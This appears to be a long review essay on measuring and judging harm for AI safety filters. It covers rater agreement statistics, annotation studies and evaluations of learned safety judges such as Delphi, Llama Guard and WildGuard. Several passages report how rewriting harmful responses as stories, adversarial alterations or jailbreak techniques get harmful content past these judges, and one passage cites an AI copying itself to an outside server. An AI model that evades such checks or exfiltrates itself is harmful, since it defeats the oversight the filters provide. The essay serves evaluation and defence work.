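Getting an AI system to report everything it knows is a problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio concedes that Scientist AI doesn't fully solve it, because the predictor might report uncertainty when it could have worked out the answer. But he argues that people can believe a well-trained predictor when it is confident and refrain from acting when it isn't. This makes hidden knowledge less dangerous, though a predictor that was unsure too often would be of little use.

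*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because many causal theories fit the same correlations. A commenter replies that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The author answers that a system relying on people's descriptions would only be indexing human knowledge.

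This answer seems too strong, because the predictor's data can include experiments run by people. But experiments leave some questions about harm open. In the example by Richens and colleagues, a clinical trial couldn't show how many patients died who would have lived without the treatment. Scientist AI couldn't learn this number from such a trial either, so its estimate would depend on its prior as well as on the data.

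Predictions can also change what they predict. Telling patients that they will probably relapse might make a relapse more likely. Bengio and colleagues handle this by having the predictor estimate what would happen if the system released a particular number. The system then looks for a number that would still be correct after its release. If several numbers qualify, it can choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of *H*, and if none do, it can look for the closest match.

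None of these replies settles what *H* should be. When an audience member asked about human values, Bengio said that society should define right and wrong, hopefully democratically. A public decision could work well for an event that most people would describe in much the same way, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server. It would be harder to use for everyday requests, where voters might all support a rule against harm but disagree about what it forbids.

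## Surveys and annotation studies: how far people agree about harm

Researchers can measure how much people disagree about harm by giving several people the same cases and comparing their verdicts. Learned judges get most of their training labels from human verdicts, and testers also score them against human verdicts, so when two careful people disagree about a case, no judge can match both.

Where a correct answer exists, disagreement also shows that some raters are wrong. If two raters give opposite verdicts on 20% of cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. High agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because both raters can make the same mistake.

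### Correcting for chance

Two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own share of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them to cases at random. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 cases and each calls 50 of them harmful. By chance, both would say "harmful" 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say "harmless" another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the raters still agree on 80 cases but each calls only 10 harmful, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to about −0.11.

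| | Each calls 50 harmful | Each calls 10 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 40 | 0 |
| Only one says "harmful" | 20 | 20 |
| Both say "harmless" | 40 | 80 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.6 | −0.11 |

The negative kappa is reasonable even though the raters agree 80% of the time, because they never agree that any particular case is harmful (right-hand column). Identifying harmful cases is the most important task of a safety filter.

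Zhou, Yao and colleagues report an extreme example in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026). Two model judges gave the same verdict on 99.2% of 2,691 responses from one AI model, but kappa was only 0.08. One judge flagged 5 responses and the other flagged 19, but only one response was flagged by both. When harm is this rare, a few verdicts can change kappa a lot, so comparing kappas between studies is risky unless harm is about equally common in both.

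### A model judge and two people

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven AI models. A language model judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent, and two people checked 1,050 of the pairs:

| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and Rater 2 | 92.6% | 0.66 |
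| Rater 1 and the judge | 95.4% | 0.83 |
| Rater 2 and the judge | 92.6% | 0.67 |

The judge agreed with Rater 1 more often than the two people agreed with each other. The published figures imply that the people disagreed about 78 pairs, and that the judge agreed with Rater 1 on 54 of these and with Rater 2 on 24. However it judged those 78, its average agreement with the two people couldn't have been higher than 96.3%. It actually averaged 94.0%, because it disagreed with both people on another 24 pairs where they agreed with each other. Those 24 pairs are much better evidence of mistakes by the judge than the 78 disputed ones.

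The two human raters also differed in how much harm they saw. Rater 1 flagged 161 responses (15%) and Rater 2 flagged 103 (10%). Both flagged only 93 of the 171 responses that at least one of them flagged. By the judge's count, harmful responses were about four times as common in this sample as in the whole collection, so the agreement figures may not hold for the rest of the collection.

### What predicts a person's verdict

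Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant for harm, from 0 (such as a question about the weather) to 100 (such as a question about trafficking children). A language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, at levels ranging from innocent to plainly harmful. An algorithm picked the 150 from these, taking 64% from the three middle levels.

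People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One was a request for the objects that academic studies most often record in cases of self-harm. Either a psychology student or someone in danger might ask this.

Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model allowed for combinations of traits. Requests involving self-harm, crime or harm to children got higher ratings, while those involving psychological or social harm tended to get lower ones. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Some traits also affected how much weight people gave to particular harms. These effects were small, but they help explain why raters disagreed.

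Knowing how a person rated other requests is more useful for predicting their ratings. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of another 50. Its average error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 23 when it instead received a written summary of the person's values and 25 when it received the group's average ratings.

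Personalisation therefore removed a bit more than a fifth of the error, but an error of 20 points is still large. Personalisation also suits some decisions better than others. A chatbot could reasonably adapt to what an adult user finds upsetting to read, but it shouldn't help with a burglary just because the user doesn't think burglary is very harmful.

### When the raters know the subject

Ordinary raters may disagree because they don't know enough about the subject. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested this indirectly, using four evaluators with personal experience of disability but no comparison group of non-experts. Two evaluators labelled each of 525 AI responses to prompts about disability. They agreed on 73% of the responses, with an average kappa of 0.31 (range 0.10 to 0.72). Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest on pity (kappa 0.09) and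 erasure, which means ignoring someone's disability where it is relevant.

The same evaluators rated the 175 prompts from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. This suggests that people can agree about which kinds of harm are worse while using different thresholds for "harmful". This evidence is limited because the rankings are of prompts while the low kappas are for responses, and because averaging ten or more prompts in each category hides disagreements about individual prompts.

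*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports even less agreement among three certified psychiatrists. After a 90-minute practice session, they used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention disorders.

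The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response explained the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 because they didn't remind the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the more lenient one gave a 4.

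Neither experts nor non-experts always disagree this much. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, two people judged whether responses to requests from standard sets of harmful prompts contained practically useful content that advanced the harmful request. They agreed on 182 of 183 responses, with a kappa of 0.96, after two responses that a rater had marked as uncertain were left out. The question was narrow, and deciding whether a response gives working instructions for a crime is much easier than deciding whether it is condescending. Zhou and colleagues had also sampled the responses at random within each combination of model and language, rather than looking for difficult ones.

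### Mistakes, unclear policies and different values

A low kappa doesn't show why people disagreed. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes: mistakes in carrying out the task, an ambiguous policy, and different values. They looked for each cause in 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, all rated by the same 123 people.

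Oesterling and colleagues' method learns a short set of rules that imitates one rater's verdicts. It lists features of each conversation, such as a false claim or a chatbot changing the subject, then finds combinations of them that predict when the rater says "unsafe". Comparing the rules for two raters, or for a rater and a panel of safety experts, shows where they disagree. As a check, the researchers gave the same language model two sets of instructions, one to treat weapons as safe and one to treat drugs as safe. The rules learned from its verdicts correctly reflected the difference.

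Among the human raters, they found examples of all three causes:

- Some people called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. This looks like a mistake.
- Some people objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was good enough.
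- A user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to call this unsafe, which may reflect different views about how firmly a chatbot should correct people.

The remedies are different too:

| Cause | Would better instructions help? | Would more raters help? |
|---|---|---|
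| Mistakes in the task | Yes, along with training and checks | Yes, unless most raters make the same mistake |
| Unclear policy | Yes, once somebody decides what the policy should say | No, though they can reveal where it is unclear |
| Different values | They can make raters apply one view, but not share it | No, they only measure the split more precisely |

The causes of disagreement are hard to separate. A rater who marks a polite reply to a hateful user as unsafe may have misread the task, or may think that politeness encourages hate. The label is the same either way, so rules learned from labels can't distinguish the two. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what people disagree about but not why. Asking the raters would help, although people don't always explain their own judgements accurately.

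Clarifying a policy can also require choosing between values. If the rubric said that every response must mention that it comes from an AI, the psychiatrists would agree in their ratings of boundaries, but the lenient psychiatrist might still think the rule was a bad one. Jafari and colleagues are therefore right that more practice sessions wouldn't settle the underlying question, though they may underestimate how much a more explicit rubric could reduce disagreement in the labels.

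Some disagreement remains even with better instructions. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes an annotation project that used about 50 pilot examples to find and fix gaps in its guidelines before five people labelled each item. All five chose different labels only about 1% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the guidelines were clear and that the remaining disagreement came from boundary cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an unclear guideline could easily split five people three to two.

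### How much of this comes from choosing hard cases?

Some of these studies deliberately favoured borderline cases. Li and colleagues took most of their requests from the middle of the range, and *Paved with True Intents* built its dataset, AIMS, from prompts that were hard to classify. It ran three classifiers on a large collection of prompts and kept those with an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%, although an appendix instead describes them as prompts that a strong safety model had misclassified. Six students then labelled the prompts. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, kappa was 0.55. The students' labels matched the original dataset's labels only 72% of the time.

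A kappa of 0.55 on cases that confused three classifiers is weak evidence of how far people agree on ordinary requests. Even on these prompts, the students usually differed by one step on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". They could also flag a prompt for removal if it was too ambiguous, and about 11% of the labels were removed, mostly for reasons like this. So the dataset leaves out many of the easiest cases and some of the hardest.

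Training the same model on the students' labels instead of the original ones raised its score on a standard measure of accuracy for harmful cases from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is small, but it shows that labels can improve a judge even without near-perfect agreement.

People generally agree more about extreme cases than about those in between. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures, annotators agreed strongly about safe and harmful cases and much less about "sensitive" ones. Part of this difference results from the labeling rule, which put cases without a majority verdict in the sensitive group.

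Studies of hard cases alone are not enough to estimate how often people would disagree about everyday requests. Suppose that 5% of requests are hard, and that two raters agree on 75% of those and 99% of the rest. They would agree on about 98% of all requests, but more than half of their disagreements would come from the hard 5%. The low kappas and the high overall agreement would both be correct, and a developer would need to know what share of requests to expect to be hard before using either.

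### Agreement and truth

If 11 raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they share a mistake, like the doctors who gave babies little pain relief.

So it matters why the raters agree. If people from different backgrounds, with no shared policy, all call something harmful, the most likely explanation is often that they can see the harm. If they agree because they followed a detailed rubric, their agreement shows that the rubric is clear, but not that it describes harm correctly. The near-perfect agreement in the study by Zhou and colleagues is partly due to its rubric, though few people would dispute that working instructions for a serious crime are harmful.

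People can disagree about harm even when there is a right answer. The evaluators in *DisaBench* may have disagreed about pity because some noticed a harm that others missed. If so, averaging their verdicts would hide useful knowledge.

### Turning several verdicts into one

Developers usually need a single label for each case, and they most often get it by majority vote. This works well against scattered mistakes, but it discards the size of the majority, so a case that splits raters 51 to 49 gets the same label as one on which they all agree. It can also outvote the raters who know most. For example, nine raters in ten may see nothing wrong with an AI listing everything that could go wrong outdoors, and their votes would override the objection of the one who has lived with agoraphobia. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall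 majority had called safe.

They suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so that a model flags whatever any group finds harmful. This keeps minorities' concerns from being ignored, but their rules can only add flags. With enough groups, such a filter could block much that most people in every group would want to allow.

Another option is to train the judge to predict the whole distribution of verdicts, for example that 60% of people would call a request harmful. This distribution differs from Young's semantic entropy, which measures disagreement about meaning, because people who mean the same thing by "harm" can still disagree about the facts. It preserves more information than a majority vote, but the developer must still choose the percentage at which to block a request.

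Even the distribution of ratings can mislead if raters have to pick one answer. Suppose that 30 of 100 people think a comment is harmful, 30 think it is harmless, and 40 think either answer is reasonable. Depending on which answer those 40 pick, between 30% and 70% of the verdicts will be "harmful", so the majority can change without anyone's opinion changing.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. When they tested five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments, the judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. The way testers collect verdicts can therefore change which judge a company chooses.

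In adjudication, annotators discuss disputed cases or another person decides them. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of tests for AI tutors, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements in the early stages, and a senior researcher decided any that remained. In a later stage with three votes per case, 152 of 3,600 cases had no majority and went to the same researcher. Adjudication works well for catching mistakes, such as an annotator judging the wrong text. It works less well for disputes about values, because the reviewer's decision is then another opinion, though one with more authority.

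*DisaBench* shows how much can depend on that opinion. The evaluators agreed that 67 of the 525 responses were harmful and disagreed about 143. A fifth rater called 57 of the disputed responses harmful, giving an overall harm rate of 23.6%. Depending on that rater's judgments, the rate could have been anywhere from about 13% to 40%. The fifth rater had tested AI systems for failures but had no personal experience of disability, which Kim and colleagues had considered essential expertise for the original evaluators.

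Averaging also causes a problem when raters hold different standards. The lenient psychiatrist's scores for boundaries averaged about 3.8, and the strict psychiatrist's about 2.1. The midpoint, about 3, reflects neither standard, and a model trained to aim for it may not satisfy either psychiatrist. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their approach before they start, so developers can openly choose between approaches instead of blending them.

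They also suggest using disagreement as a signal to be more careful, for example by sending a case to a human reviewer. This seems sensible where a delay does little harm. But the system has to reply immediately to a message from someone who may be suicidal, so the developer has to decide in advance which of the experts the system should follow.

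## Controlled experiments: how well learned judges do

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online and let the public ask it for moral verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes its training data as 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, which crowdworkers had made for earlier datasets. Nobody gave Delphi a definition of right, wrong or harm, but it could still answer that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

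Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that Delphi matched the crowdworkers on 92.8% of new cases from the same datasets. GPT-4 matched them on 79.5%, but the comparison favours Delphi because GPT-4 hadn't been given any of the crowdworkers' verdicts. Adding examples to the prompt raised the older GPT-3's score from 60.2% to 82.8%. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of its training data, so a model that already has broad knowledge of the world seems to need fairly few examples to match most of these crowdworkers' verdicts.

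Delphi's mistakes were often strange. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers out of it, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers as saying that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because you are in a hurry. Some of these mistakes come from distribution shift. Delphi learned from crowdworkers' judgments, which covered few cases like "mass genocide for greater good", in which an enormous harm comes with a pleasant-sounding purpose.

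Other mistakes came from the backgrounds of the crowdworkers, who were mostly educated white Americans. Delphi labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those about people's wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The original wording may therefore be part of the problem, since it can describe either what people are entitled to or what they get.

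The team tried two fixes. Training on corrected answers to questions from the public website cut the 1.3% to 0.7%. Combining Delphi with ten written moral principles, such as "do not kill", improved its accuracy on provocative questions by 3.7% but reduced it on ordinary ones by 2%. A few explicit rules can evidently catch some of a learned judge's worst mistakes.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a model like Delphi is "unsafe at any accuracy". They say it can at best mimic the judgments of the people who labelled its data, as they stood at the time of labelling. They also object that an average of opinions can't replace public debate about ethics, and that giving moral verdicts is a normative act even if the developers only meant to describe what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early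 response to Delphi, adds that we should expect a description of people's views to contain conflicting ones.

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts people's judgements and doesn't prescribe a moral truth. That fairly describes what the 92.8% measures, but it doesn't answer the objection about how the predictions are used. If a company blocks a request because a model predicts that people would disapprove, the company is still deciding what its users may do.

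Talat and colleagues also complain that the training data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is a judgement about health rather than morality. That verdict is relevant to detecting harm, but many of the things Delphi calls rude do little harm. High accuracy on its labels is therefore only indirect evidence that it could judge harm.

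### Newer judges on standard tests

Developers of newer judges concentrate on harm and often report a score called F1. If *p* is a judge's precision and *s* is the share of harmful cases it catches, then

F1 = 2*ps* / (*p* + *s*).

A judge that catches 80% of harmful cases, and is right about 90% of the cases it flags, has an F1 score of about 85%. The largest model in *RealGuard* (2026) averages 84.9% on a version of this score across spotting harmful requests, spotting harmful responses and recognising refusals, though the last task isn't really a judgement of harm. Llama Guard 3, an older judge from Meta that researchers still use, scored 68.8% on requests and 65.1% on responses.

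Judges that receive a written policy can do better still on their developers' tests. The judge in *Jev-Guard* (2026) first chooses the relevant policy from a branching collection on subjects such as privacy and cybersecurity, then applies it. It judged safety correctly in 93.7% of 7,033 cases, averaging 58 milliseconds per verdict.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained judges to read a policy of up to 100 rules and a record of what an AI agent did. Sending a document to a colleague might be fine under one company's policy and forbidden under another's. The training data therefore included pairs of cases that differed only in the policy, and others that differed only in what the agent did. The researchers compared several judges on their own test and on DynaBench, an earlier test from the developers of a rival judge called DynaGuard:

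| Judge | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard (4 billion parameters) | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard (8 billion parameters) | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters, fixed categories of harm) | 59.0% | 51.6% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did about 16 to 18 points better on the test that their own developers had built. DynaBench covers conversations rather than agents' actions, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who read only one developer's results would still get a flattering picture of that developer's model. Qwen3Guard caught fewer than 2% of the violations in DynaBench, but this doesn't show that it judges harm poorly, because the test includes rules unrelated to harm, such as "Never use emojis".

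### Following the policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which a judge reads a conversation and a policy and has to name every rule the conversation breaks and no others. At the first of three levels, each rule stands alone. At the second, some rules create exceptions or extra requirements, as when a research project needs written consent before it may use location data. At the third, the researchers rewrote the policies with invented concepts, so a judge couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, named exactly the right rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels.

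These figures make the judges look worse than they are, because the policies contain about 20 rules on average. If a judge is right about each rule 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 20 right only 54% of the time. At 90% per rule, it will do so about 12% of the time. For a filter that only has to decide whether to block a conversation, correctly naming one broken rule may be enough. The drop between levels still matters, because it suggests that some of the success at the first level depended on familiar ideas of harm as well as on the text of the policy.

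*LPG* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the rules each conversation broke, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. A general-purpose model changed its verdict 64% of the time, and 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard, which was trained specially for this work, did so only 36% of the time. In the other cases, it kept labelling the conversation unsafe even though the policy no longer forbade it.

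This is a defect in a judge whose job is to apply the policy. A developer who deletes a rule expects the verdicts to change, and can't tell from reading the new policy that they haven't. The same behavior could occasionally be useful if the developer deleted an important rule by accident, but nobody can rely on that without knowing what the judge is responding to.

### Changing the style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how four judges respond to a change that shouldn't matter. They took 100 responses from AI models, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite each one as a list, a news report or a story. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time. Rewriting the responses as stories had the largest effect:

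| Judge | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The exact sizes of these increases are uncertain because the test included only 50 harmful responses. The HarmBench judge's miss rate rose 24 points, which is 12 more misses, and WildGuard's rose 10 points, which is five more. On stories, three of the judges flagged fewer responses, both harmful and harmless, as they would if their thresholds were higher, while Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly more. WildGuard's overall accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%, although it missed six times as many harmful responses. The list format made little difference to any of the judges.

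Deliberate attempts to mislead a judge can reduce its accuracy far more than a change of style does. Eiras and colleagues altered responses to confuse the judges while leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, missed every harmful response under two of the three alterations. The HarmBench judge was less accurate on the original responses but was affected much less by the alterations, although it also failed badly when the researchers applied one of them more heavily. The most accurate judge on ordinary cases may therefore be the wrong one to use against people who are trying to get past it.

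In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) used earlier results to choose the safest of several AI models. The chosen model's rate of harmful output was 0.3 to 3 percentage points higher than that of the best choice in hindsight when the new requests were of familiar kinds, and 4.5 to 11.3 points higher when whole categories of harm were new.

### Is it a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the least favorable result, concluding that safety judges perform only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from a standard collection to four AI models, asking some directly and using four techniques for getting past the models' safeguards with others. An automated judge screened the responses, and people rated those it flagged on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

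Human annotators labelled 6,642 responses, 1,437 (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless. (The paper swaps these percentages.) The researchers reduced these to a set of 2,746, half of them harmful, and compared the human labels with those of four other judges. The paper gives two figures for average accuracy, about 53% and about 57%. Accuracy varied with the combination of model, technique and subject. For direct requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from one model and 58% of those from another.

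These accuracies apply only to responses the screening judge flagged, which leaves out nearly all the easy cases. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 responses and correctly passes 9,000 plain refusals. If it is right about 55% of the other 1,000, its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but testers who label only those 1,000 will report 55%. The four judges probably also share some of the screening judge's mistakes, and if so, the selected cases are especially hard for them. The number of harmful responses the screening judge missed is unknown because nobody labelled the responses it passed.

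The labels also affect the result. The raters scored whether the model complied with the request, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. A judge that looks for usable information, as the rubric in *When Do Model Internals Help?* requires, would be marked wrong for rating such instructions harmless.

The experiment does show that flags can be very misleading in tests of this kind. Nearly four in five of the flagged responses that people labelled were harmless. Researchers often use such flags to measure how well a safeguard works. In one comparison, the technique that had seemed most successful became the least successful once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They suggest collecting several flagged responses to each request before concluding that a safeguard has failed. This seems sensible, but it won't help much if all the flags have the same cause.

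### Confidence and agreement

A judge that makes mistakes under distribution shift would be easier to use if its stated confidence fell at the same time, but the evidence is discouraging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* summarises a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that several such judges tended to be overconfident. Their calibration became worse when they judged attempts to get past a safeguard or responses from different models, which are the cases where a developer would most want accurate confidence estimates.

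Developers can often repair a judge's calibration afterwards by adjusting its probabilities, provided that it still scores harmful cases higher than harmless ones. A judge called JailJudge hardly did this for responses from one of the four models. Given one harmful and one harmless response, it would score the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on how the researchers made the request. Changing its threshold wouldn't help much, and recalibrating it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses would only move most of its probabilities towards 50%.

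Another possible warning sign is disagreement between judges. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put 346 harmful requests to five AI models under four conditions, which differed in the documents that the models could consult. Three automated judges then assessed the responses. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48. Overall, the judges flagged similar shares of the responses, but they flagged different kinds of harm:

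| Subject of the request | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma rarely flags fraud, probably because none of its four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material) covers cheating people out of money. Some of the disagreement between judges is therefore about what counts as harm rather than what the responses contain. A developer who replaces one judge with another may change the working definition of harm without editing any policy.

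The researchers counted a response as unsafe if at least two of the three judges flagged it. This reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but on fraud it nearly amounts to requiring Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to agree. When the researchers read some of the responses themselves, they found several that the judges probably shouldn't have passed, typically about historical events or nonviolent crimes.

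Agreement among judges can also be misleading. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous about some kinds of request but consistently disagreed with the human labels. On cases that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. If its mistakes had been independent, its accuracy should have stayed near 54%. Adding a fourth judge of this kind to a panel of three would do little to catch their shared mistakes.

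### What a high score can hide

Two judges can be equally accurate but respond to different things. Researchers can investigate what a language model responds to by using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "harmful" from some of the model's internal numbers. Some probes distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that the models represent harm.

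*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that high accuracy on familiar collections of requests can be misleading. The study's probes, which judge requests using a model's internal numbers, were right more than 98% of the time on new requests from the collections they had trained on. On two other collections, they caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests. A method that only counts words and short phrases was right between 84% and 100% of the time on the familiar collections, so a judge could do very well there without understanding the requests.

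Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request with something innocent and keeping the rest, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes misclassified most of these requests as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. Accuracy recovered to 83% to 100% when the researchers rephrased the innocent requests, so the probes had apparently learned how the harmful requests were phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

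The chest x-ray detector described earlier failed in much the same way, because its positive and negative examples came from different collections. The bread test reveals this problem without requiring anyone to define harm. People can be confident that asking how to make bread is harmless, so a judge that flags the question has responded to something other than harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

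Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found better evidence that models represent something like harm. They studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which read the user's request followed by a few standard symbols marking its end. The researchers recorded each model's internal numbers at the end of the request and again after those symbols.

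Models usually refuse harmful requests, so it is hard to tell whether their internal activations reflect harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, but after the closing symbols that follow it, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

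The researchers turned the first pattern into a score. If *h* stands for the model's internal numbers for a new request at some layer, the score there is

similarity(*h*, average harmful request) − similarity(*h*, average harmless request).

They averaged this over all the layers and called a request harmful if the average was above zero. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused tended to score low, and many of the harmful requests it had wrongly accepted scored above zero.

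A pattern in the numbers might not affect what a model does, so the researchers also changed the numbers. They added the difference between the average numbers for harmful and harmless requests, which they call the harmfulness direction. To separate its effect from that of refusal, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding a similar direction for refusal generally left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions represent different things.

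The score also worked as a judge, after only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. On one group of harmful requests that people had reworded to get past the three models, it caught 42%, 65% and 75%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 0%, 7% and 18%. But for one of the models and another kind of rewording, the score caught 54% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91%. When the researchers trained the models to comply with harmful requests, the models began to comply, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

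These results are in some tension with those of Wang and colleagues, who used some of the same collections of requests. Their probes misclassified harmless questions containing alarming words as harmful, but Zhao and colleagues' score correctly classified as harmless 79% to 100% of the questions of this kind that the models had refused. This may be because the probes mostly read the last layer, while the score combined all layers. Simple averages may also pick up fewer accidental features of the training examples than a trained probe does. A model could represent harm fairly well even if a probe trained on a poor set of examples learned to rely on an easier cue.

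### Tracking harm or predicting raters

Even a score that isn't skewed by phrasing might track either whether a request is harmful or whether the people who supplied the labels would call it harmful. The two match wherever the labellers are right. Bengio and colleagues faced the same problem in distinguishing theories that predict harm from theories that predict records of harm.

Predicting people's opinions is a good way to reach some verdicts, such as whether a remark is rude, because a remark that nearly everyone in a community finds rude is rude there. But a mixture of cleaning products can be dangerous even if every labeller thinks it is safe.

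Suppose labellers consistently get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, all about household chemicals. A judge that identified harm perfectly would match 95% of the labels, while one that predicted the labellers perfectly would match 100%. A developer who chose the judge that matched more labels would therefore pick the one that repeats the labellers' mistakes. If the 50 mistakes were random instead, neither judge could predict them, and both would match about 95% of the labels.

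Training on sources such as chemistry textbooks can give a model information about some subjects that its labellers lack. The model could then detect a danger they missed, but training would still reward it for matching their labels. Delphi is especially closely tied to its labellers because its developers set out to predict people's judgements. A general-purpose model given only a written policy is less closely tied to any one group of labellers, though it may still repeat mistakes that are common in its training text.

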